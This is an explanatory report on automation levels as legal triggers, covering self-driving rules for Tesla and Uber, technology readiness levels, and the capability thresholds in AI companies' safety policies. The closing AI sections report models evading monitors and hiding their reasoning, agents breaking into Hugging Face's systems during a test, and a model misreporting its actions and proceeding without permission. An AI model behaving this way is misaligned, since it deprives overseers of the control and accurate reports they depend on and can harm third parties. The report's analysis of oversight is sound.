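When a legal duty starts at a numbered level, companies have a reason to declare the level that suits them. For years California let Tesla put unfinished driving software on public streets without the permits and reports that Waymo needed, because Tesla declared the software Level 2. The state changed its rules in 2026 so that officials can disregard such a declaration, and Britain has replaced the levels with a legal test of whether a vehicle can drive itself. German and United Nations rules allowed carmakers to sell Level 3 systems, but few did. Technology readiness levels (TRLs) have had related problems when used as conditions for public funding.

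### Uber in San Francisco

California's first law on automated cars, passed in 2012, defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive a car without a person's active physical control or monitoring. The text on LegiScan excludes driver aids such as adaptive cruise control and traffic-jam assistance, as long as they can't drive the car without someone controlling or monitoring it. To apply the law, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing autonomous cars to have a permit, $5 million of insurance and trained test drivers. Companies also had to report crashes and "disengagements", when the system failed or the test driver took over.

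On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit. That same day, the DMV ordered it to stop. Reuters' *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported that 20 other companies already had the permit. Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving team, replied in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that Uber's cars fell outside the legal definition because they couldn't drive without a person monitoring them. According to *Uber's DMV showdown is a make or break for self-driving cars* (Blum, 2016), he compared them to the thousands of local cars that already had Tesla's Autopilot or similar aids.

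The cars did need supervision, as Levandowski said, and two technicians sat in the front of each one. But nearly every self-driving prototype needs supervision at first, so if that exempted a car from the rules, hardly any company would have needed a testing permit.

A week after the launch, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, quotes the department as saying that the cars were autonomous vehicles and that Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. Uber took the cars off California's roads (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*) and returned the next year with a permit.

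The DMV then rewrote its definition to cover test cars that still need a supervising driver, as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) explains. The new rule still excluded driver assistance that needs a person's constant control or active monitoring (California DMV, 2020). But a Level 4 prototype and a Level 2 feature may both need constant supervision, and because the difference lies in what the company is trying to build, an observer can't always tell them apart by watching the car.

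### Tesla's Level 2 software

In October 2020 Tesla began giving some customers a trial version of Full Self-Driving, software that steers, brakes and turns on city streets while the driver watches. Tesla told the DMV that the software did not make the cars autonomous. *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (Axios, 2021) reports that the company listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. The Deep Dive quotes a December letter in which Tesla's lawyer said the final release of the city-streets feature would also stay at Level 2.

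A month later Elon Musk told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. DMV officials asked Tesla about its plans in a call in March 2021. According to their notes, which Insurance Journal (2021) reported, a Tesla engineer said that a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) adds that Tesla couldn't say whether it would improve fast enough to reach Level 5 by the end of the year. This suggests that the company was working towards Level 5, despite what its lawyer had written about one feature.

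Tesla's aim mattered because an SAE level depends on what the maker designs the system to do. Government Technology's *DMV Remains Mum on Safety Probe of Self-Driving Teslas* (2022) reported the view of Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, whose research group advised the DMV on technical questions. He thought Tesla had made clear that it was designing for autonomous driving. The DMV nevertheless kept the software outside its rules because the software required a human operator, though the agency's director promised a state senator to revisit the question. According to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022), if the DMV reclassified the cars, Tesla would have to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, and the state would publish the reports.

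Tesla's argument was close to the one the DMV had rejected from Uber. The department could distinguish the two cases because Uber openly said it was developing driverless cars, while Tesla had promised in writing that its feature would remain driver assistance. But Uber's testers were trained employees and Tesla's were ordinary customers, so California exempted Tesla's arrangement while supervising Uber's, which was more cautious.

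The DMV had more success against the software's name. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings but gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla avoided the suspension by no longer using the name in its Californian marketing (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which it dropped in Europe in October 2026 after German objections (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026).

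The naming case depended on the software being only driver assistance. The DMV argued that the advertisements were false because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when the advertisements ran or when it brought the case. If Tesla had shown that they could, it would have had a defence against the false advertising charge, but the testing rules would have applied to it.

Declaring a low level also has a drawback for a company that wants to run driverless taxis, because miles that customers drive with Level 2 software don't count towards a permit for a driverless service. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million autonomous test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026) found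 that Tesla logged none in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. Tesla's "robotaxi" service in the San Francisco area has therefore used human drivers, as NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* explains.

### The same car at two levels

A company's declaration decides which duties apply. In an invented example, two companies install identical software in identical cars, and a person has to correct each car about once every 50 miles. Company A says it is developing a driverless taxi, while Company B says it is selling driver assistance and has no plans to remove the driver.

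Each company first chooses the level that matches its stated purpose, so A's software is Level 4 and B's is Level 2. The state then applies its definition of an autonomous vehicle, which covers A's car but not B's. The table shows what followed under California's rules before 2026.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Declared level | 4 | 2 |
| State testing permit | Required | Not required |
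| Person at the wheel | Trained test driver | Any licensed customer |
| Crash reports to the DMV under the testing rules | Required | Not required |
| Reports of each disengagement | Required | Not required |

Both cars run the same software, but a pedestrian is probably safer crossing in front of A's because it has a trained driver behind the wheel. Company B can also use its customers' driving to improve the software for years, then declare it Level 4 once it works. Until then, the state would receive none of the reports that A had to file.

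Few people would guess from the term "partial automation" that a Level 2 car can have an empty driver's seat. Tesla describes Actually Smart Summon as Level 2 in a filing with the federal road safety agency. The feature drives an empty car across a car park to its owner, who is supposed to watch and stop it if necessary. The label is defensible because someone is supervising.

### California's rules in 2026

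California has since made its use of the levels more explicit. *CA AB1777*, which became law in 2024, added Levels 3, 4 and 5 to the state's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle. The DMV completed new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to the legal site Inside Global Tech.

The testing rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* describe an autonomous vehicle as "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Level 3, 4 or 5. Having a person monitor the car doesn't change its status, which rules out the argument Uber made in 2016. Officials may use any relevant information to decide whether a feature meets the definition, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage. They could therefore weigh a chief executive's public promises against the company's letters.

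The wording still leaves room for dispute. Just before the phrase about goals, the definition requires that the vehicle *is* capable of operating without a person's control or monitoring. A company with unfinished software could argue that its vehicle fails this condition, whatever the design goal. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) summarised a clearer draft, which mentioned the design goal in that condition too. The new power will matter only if the DMV uses it, and the department spent years reviewing Tesla's software without reclassifying it.

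The California DMV has also dropped disengagement reports because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, they gave no meaningful safety insights. A cautious test driver who took over often could make a good system look bad. Companies now report only takeovers caused by a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. This is a better measure of failure, but it gives companies another classification to make, and they don't have to report a takeover they record as a precaution.

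The duties for a service or a car on sale differ between the higher levels. The DMV's deployment rules, in a second *Order to Adopt*, require most companies to drive 50,000 test miles under a permit in the conditions where the system will operate. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one, though some of these may be in other states. A company applying with a Level 3 feature must report malfunctions that made a driver take over, while one applying with Level 4 or 5 must report vehicles that got stuck. This makes sense because a Level 3 car can hand a problem to its driver, but a driverless car may block the road.

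### Crash reports that include Level 2

The federal government set a lower trigger in June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving Level 2 systems as well as those at Levels 3 to 5. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the software switched itself off or the driver took over at the last moment.

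NHTSA published its first data in June 2022, covering about ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems, 273 of them in Teslas, and 130 with more automated systems. If the order had started at Level 3, the agency would have missed 392 of the 522 reports, or 75%. The numbers don't show which systems were more dangerous, because NHTSA didn't know how many miles people had driven with them. Reporting also differed between companies, since Tesla could detect crashes remotely while some other carmakers had to wait for a customer to complain.

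The order still uses levels to decide how much companies must report. Makers of Level 2 systems report only serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag, while companies with more automated systems must also report many minor ones. NHTSA relaxed the requirements for both groups in 2025. A company can reduce its reporting by declaring its system Level 2, but it must still report fatal crashes.

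NHTSA's power to order recalls doesn't depend on a car's level of automation. In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The next year the agency opened another investigation, into Full Self-Driving, which it described as a "partial automation system" in its request for information. These cases support a complaint Canellas and Haga made in 2020, that many states allowed automation up to Level 2 without formal regulation, and that all five fatal Tesla crashes up to then had happened at that level.

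### Germany and the United Nations

Germany legalised Level 3 driving in June 2017, before anyone sold a Level 3 car. Its amended Road Traffic Act uses the terms "highly automated" and "fully automated" instead of SAE's numbers. Drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic, but must be ready to take control when the system prompts them or when circumstances make it obvious that they should. The manufacturer must declare in the system's description that the system meets the Act's conditions. The system must also pass technical approval.

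The rules for that approval came later with UN Regulation 157, which has been in force since January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-like roads without the driver's supervision. For example, if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. It also has to record when the system was driving, which helps investigators settle who was responsible. The United Nations promoted the regulation as its first binding rules for Level 3, but the legal trigger is a specific function with its own tests, so a carmaker can't obtain approval merely by labelling its system Level 3.

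In 2021 Germany passed a law for driverless vehicles, which correspond roughly to Level 4. They may operate only in areas the authorities have approved, and a human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the vehicle off or authorise a manoeuvre remotely. The driverless parking system at Stuttgart airport was an early result of this law.

### Did anyone use the laws for Level 3?

Germany's 2017 law applied to no car for almost five years. Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the two carmakers that went on to sell Level 3 there, have since left it out of revised models. Regulation 157 was necessary for selling Level 3 in Germany, but it wasn't enough to make Level 3 a success.

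At least one carmaker is still pursuing Level 3. Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* that Volkswagen received a permit to test Level 3 cars in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver them in 2027. If carmakers return to Level 3 in Europe, the rules for it will already be in place.

Low use doesn't show that the laws were a mistake, because passing a law early costs little compared with developing a car, and without it Mercedes-Benz could not have let its customers look away from the road. The greater drawback may have been the time regulators spent preparing for Level 3 while carmakers were selling ever more capable Level 2 systems to far more people. UN Regulation 171, which is specific to these newer assistants, came into force only in September 2024, more than three years after the rules for Level 3. Regulators who assumed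 that the next level would soon replace the current one had reason to write the Level 3 rules first, but Level 2, which was already on the road, turned out to need more attention.

### Britain's legal test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. A vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The government decides whether a vehicle passes, applying safety principles that must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

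The Act largely follows a January 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend legal reforms. The commissions accepted that the levels were useful to engineers but thought them unsuitable for deciding who is legally responsible. A court needs to know whether the person in the driver's seat was driving. The commissions therefore wanted a public authority to examine the evidence and draw one clear line between features that assist a driver and those that replace one.

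The commissions also worried about what the law could fairly expect of someone who had stopped watching the road. At Level 3, a person has to respond to an obvious vehicle failure even if the system gives no warning, and California's deployment rules include this duty in their definition of a "fallback-ready user". The commissions thought people who were not monitoring the car should only have to respond to a clear request to take over, with enough time to understand the situation. A Level 3 feature can still qualify as self-driving in Britain, but only if it is safe without further help from its user.

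Under the Act, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. An authorised company takes responsibility instead. Carmakers therefore have a reason to seek the higher status, because they can offer customers time away from driving only if the government agrees that the car is safe enough. In California, the higher status would have given Tesla more duties and its customers no comparable benefit while they still had to supervise the software.

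A maker's declaration still matters under the British test. Because the test includes what the maker intended, a company can sell a very capable system as driver assistance and never apply for authorisation. But its customers then remain legally responsible for the driving, and the Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself. Under the Act, Tesla would have risked prosecution if it had relied on a Level 2 label in its letters while suggesting in its advertisements that the system could do more.

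Nobody can yet tell how well this works in practice. In 2025 the government said it would allow trials of driverless taxi services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### Readiness levels as gates

Makers have the opposite incentive, to claim a higher level, when their funding depends on reaching it. Since 2006, US law has required an official to certify, before full development of a major weapon programme begins, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. The wording matches TRL 6, though the statute gives no number. An independent review has to support the certification, which makes this requirement stricter than a level that makers assign to their own technology.

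Officials can waive the requirement if the Department of Defense could not otherwise meet critical national security objectives. They must tell Congress within 30 days and review the programme every year until it meets the condition. This leaves a record, so someone can later check whether the immature technology caused the expected problems.

The gate is TRL 6, one level below the TRL 7 that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommends. In its 2009 assessment of 47 weapon programmes, GAO found that they had more knowledge of their technology, designs and manufacturing at key decisions than programmes in earlier years. Most still went ahead with far less knowledge than GAO considered good practice. The new law may have contributed to the improvement, but the department was also changing its own acquisition policies in the same period.

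A programme can also avoid the gate by taking the department's fast route for prototypes and urgent equipment. Programmes on this route are outside the legal definition of a major defence acquisition programme, so the certification doesn't apply to them. Congress created the route to save time, and managers may have chosen it for that reason rather than to avoid the certification. Many programmes entered it with immature technology and were not required to prove that technology first.

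The certification also depends on which technologies the programme lists as critical. In December 2017 GAO found that the Navy's readiness assessment of the Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles, had understated the technical risk. The Navy had left several important technologies off its critical list, including the reactor and the integrated power system, although they needed further development and testing. This could happen without anyone assigning a false TRL, because a technology that isn't on the list doesn't need to pass.

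The European Union uses TRLs to divide research funding. Many calls for proposals specify the level a project should reach, and some set the level at which it should start. The European Innovation Council, for example, has one scheme for early research up to about TRL 4, another that takes results from there to TRL 5 or 6, and a third for companies closer to the market. This helps applicants find the right scheme and stops a laboratory idea from competing with a nearly finished product.

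It also gives them a reason to report whatever level qualifies for funding. If a scheme starts at TRL 4, a team at TRL 3 may overstate its level by one, and a team at TRL 5 may understate its level by one so that its promised progress looks larger. Reviewers usually have to judge this from a written proposal, and they have little chance of catching a difference of one level, since even Bombardier's own reviewers couldn't always agree on what a level required. In 2017, Mihály Héder traced the scale's spread from NASA to the EU and argued that it had become less concrete as people used it outside its original setting. For example, a "relevant environment" is fairly clear for a satellite part but much less clear for a new teaching method.

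Funders rarely publish a second, independent rating of the same project, so it is hard to say how common inflated levels are. The strongest evidence comes from inside organisations. For example, staff at some weapons factories admitted raising manufacturing readiness scores when a milestone was due.

### Why lawmakers still use levels

Lawmakers who use the levels don't have to invent their own terms. The California DMV chose J3016 because it is the leading standard for driving automation, and engineers in other states and countries already know it. When several places use the same definition, a company can work out in advance whether it will need a permit. If each state wrote its own, the same car might count as autonomous in Nevada but not in Arizona.

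Lawmakers don't always copy the vocabulary accurately. In 2016 a group that included the R Street Institute objected, in *Coalition provides comments on California's proposed regulations for autonomous vehicles*, that California's draft rules used the term "autonomous vehicle" 189 times. J3016 recommends against such terms because its levels describe features rather than whole vehicles. The 2026 rules partly solve this because their test is whether a vehicle has any feature at Level 3 or above.

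To be predictable, a law also needs a fixed definition, which will go out of date. California's new rules refer to the April 2021 edition of J3016, which SAE International replaced in September 2026, about five months after the DMV finished them. A lawyer in California must now use the old text while engineers learn the new one. Having the rules automatically follow the latest edition would be worse, because a private committee could then change who needs a permit without any vote or public consultation by the state.

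The other advantage is that an official can check a declared level by reading a form, whereas testing whether a car drives safely without supervision takes specialists, data and time. The Law Commissions began their review in 2018, so Britain will have spent about nine years on its alternative if the full scheme starts on schedule. Much of that time went on questions of liability that any country would have to answer, but a small regulator could not easily copy the whole system.

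A regulator can avoid most of the work of checking declared levels by investigating only those that conflict with other evidence. California's 2026 rules allow this. Tesla's case would have been an obvious one to investigate, because the company's lawyer and its chief executive gave incompatible accounts of the same software's future.

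## How have AI capability thresholds worked as triggers?

AI companies have strengthened their safeguards several times because a model might have passed a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which a company or law requires specific safeguards. Usually they acted because they could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous, though tests hadn't shown that it was. But in September 2026, OpenAI declared that its model Astra had passed the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, and released it two days later. AI companies write these thresholds themselves, decide when a model has passed one and can change the wording, much as carmakers declare their cars' SAE levels. European and Californian laws use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a trigger, which is easier to check but has become a weaker guide to what the model can do.

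### What each threshold sets off

A capability threshold ties duties to a particular danger, unlike OpenAI's five-level ladder, which ranks general ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and one for the automation of research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets both a High and a Critical threshold for biological and chemical abilities, for cybersecurity, and for AI's ability to improve itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and one that reaches Critical could open new ones.

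Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework critical capability levels. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", so that staff have time to prepare. In 2025 its model Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level.

| Framework | Example of a threshold | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
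| Anthropic (July 2026) | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, limits on access and protection against theft, at least as strong as those of 2025 |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Meaningful help for a novice in making a known biological or chemical weapon | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Safeguards during development as well |
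| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Enough help with major cyberattacks to add severe harm | A review of the case for the model's safety before release, and stronger protection against theft |

Senior managers make the final decision at each company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the safeguards are adequate, then inform the board. The board has to approve the decision only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that rival models already pose similar risks.

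### How the wording changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined an ascending series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Each level described a class of models and the safeguards they needed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

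Anthropic gradually dismantled its system of levels. In October 2024 it began using the levels for safeguards only. It also downgraded one trigger, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests. Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it first considered, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", since a model may be close to one threshold and far from another. Critics of the SAE levels had objected in much the same way to using one number for several things.

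The threshold for automated research has been especially hard to define. In 2025 Anthropic had two versions, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and one for a dramatic acceleration of progress. In its rewritten policy of February 2026, Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either AI improving twice as fast or researchers becoming twice as productive, so in April Anthropic specified the first. In July it added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

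A model now passes if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also counts as passed if progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year. Together they are worth a ninefold increase in computation:

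normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

twice the rate of progress: 9 × 9 = 81

The second figure is 81 rather than 18 because each year's growth multiplies the previous year's. Such a rate is hard to measure precisely enough. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving was too rough to show whether the pace of progress had doubled. It also covered only clearly defined tasks, while the threshold applies to AI's abilities as a whole.

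OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, rated every model Low, Medium, High or Critical. The 2025 revision kept only High and Critical, replacing the rating scale with two triggers. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, accepts that the lower levels may have had no practical function, because any decent model would reach Medium, but argues that they still helped people think about how dangerous different models were. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and now handles that risk through its other policies.

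Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, or a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so allowing high-risk models with safeguards was a smaller change than it sounds. The exception for rivals' releases was more important because it made OpenAI's limit depend on what its competitors did.

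### Claude Opus 4 and the third safety level

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force required stronger safeguards to be ready before release unless a model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to apply them if it couldn't show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below, even without proof that the model could help someone build a weapon.

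In one test, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of error of 13 points. If both were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 / 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 / 12). The test measured the quality of the written plans and did not measure whether people could carry them out in a laboratory.

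Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and described its decision as precautionary and provisional. It did rule this out for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose users had scored 42%. The decision was reasonable given such uncertain evidence, but May 2025 is only the date when Anthropic stopped being confident that the dangerous ability was absent, so it is not a reliable date for scoring forecasts of when the ability arrived.

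The safeguards were mostly ready because the company had started early. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated record of its policy changes, and the October 2024 entry already lists the planned safeguards: access controls, real-time filters on requests and answers, monitoring of conversations afterwards, and a rapid response when somebody gets around the filters. The policy gave staff a reason to build these safeguards before any model needed them.

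But Anthropic also narrowed the security standard eight days before the release. Under the earlier standard, the only insiders it didn't have to guard against were highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new standard exempted all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, so a few employees able to steal the model added little to that danger. That is plausible for this threshold, but because of the timing, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met its earlier standard.

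Anthropic faced a similar decision about automated research in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on that judgement alone. Anthropic would have had to produce roughly the same report if the model had crossed the threshold.

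### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

OpenAI took the same approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The company treated the system as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching the threshold, and had already begun expanding its tests and security controls.

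In February 2026, OpenAI classified a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI again called this a precaution, since it had no definitive proof that the model could automate an attack from beginning to end. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at High.

Treating a possible threshold crossing as a real one makes sense when missing a real crossing would do much more harm than a false alarm. If OpenAI wrongly classifies a model as High, some biologists and security engineers get unnecessary refusals, whereas if it wrongly leaves the model unclassified, someone may get help with a weapon. However, a company can easily take this approach only when it has already built the safeguards. If acting would mean stopping work, the company has a stronger incentive to find reasons to doubt that the model crossed the threshold.

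### Astra passes the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold. It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

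OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had crossed the threshold. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three main pieces of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two unreported flaws. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

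These working attacks are much stronger evidence than a written plan for a weapon. OpenAI still had to make one judgement, because the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems and the expert tests that OpenAI describes covered only a browser and an operating system. It reasonably inferred that a model able to defeat those two could defeat others.

The safeguards weren't ready in early August. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that revision, objected that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical abilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was still defining part of that response while it trained the model. It paused some work on Astra, required stronger isolation from the internet, and began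 monitoring all of Astra's use of software tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still paused on 18 August because their computing environments didn't meet the new standard. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored.

Some delay of this kind is hard to avoid with any trigger that applies to development. A company can't test a model until it has at least partly trained it, so by the time a test shows that safeguards are needed, the company has already done some of the dangerous work. Only a forecast made before training could trigger the safeguards in time.

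The threshold was only part of the reason for the slowdown. In the weeks before the announcement, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. After this incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It cited both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down.

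The Hugging Face incident also exposed a gap between the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, and the safeguards for High models were mainly required for release. OpenAI believes its product safeguards would have prevented the break-in, but the agents were running in an internal test. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised protections by stage, from research through internal use to public release.

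OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first raising the possibility of a Critical rating. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged this restriction would also block some legitimate work by people defending their systems.

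In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). OpenAI therefore added other layers, such as filters outside the model and closer checks on suspicious accounts. However, its monitoring had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. In ordinary tests, though, Astra stayed within its permitted limits more reliably. In a simulated version of the task behind the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never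 did.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had already withdrawn its own commitment to stop by the time OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. The policy Anthropic published on 24 February 2026 separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most dangerous abilities, Anthropic thinks the industry should be able to make a strong case that no user, thief, employee or misaligned model will cause a catastrophe. It says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

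Anthropic's reason is that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy still promises a delay in two cases. Anthropic will hold back a model that passes the research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will hold its own model back until its safeguards are as good. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when pausing would harm Anthropic most and when its argument against pausing alone is strongest.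 The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and it clarified in April that it remains free to choose one.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time magazine that he worried about losing the old fixed thresholds for stopping development. Without them, danger can increase gradually, with no single moment that prompts a response. And if every company makes its own restraint conditional on the others', no company has to go first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had listed conditions for halting development among the features that company policies shared, so Anthropic's change weakened something close to an industry norm.

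Anthropic is right that one company's pause could achieve little. Its promise to pause never led to one, but it did give staff a deadline for building the ASL-3 safeguards. The company counts that pressure as a success of the old policy and hopes to preserve it with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Anthropic states that the goals are not hard commitments. If it misses one, it has to explain why, but it can still release its next model.

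### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. No capability threshold triggered the decision. The model's predecessor was already on sale with a Critical rating, so a second Critical rating would not by itself have prevented the release.

The problem was how the model behaved. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) described two areas in which it had become worse. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more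 persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful but could lead it to finish tasks that nobody authorised.

Capability thresholds measure what a model can do, while these alignment tests measured what it tended to do. Behavior can get worse as capability rises. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and behaved better, but GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable still and behaved worse in some respects. A framework that bases duties only on capability would have treated the two Astra models alike.

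The decision is therefore evidence that OpenAI will give up a release date for safety reasons, but it is weak evidence of how well thresholds work. OpenAI has not published the score that GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed, so outsiders can't check how far it fell short or whether a later model met the same standard.

### Laws that count computation

Lawmakers in Europe and California avoided judging abilities at the first step. Their triggers count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model.

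| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | All computation meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and making artificial training data | The original training and later fine-tuning or other material changes |
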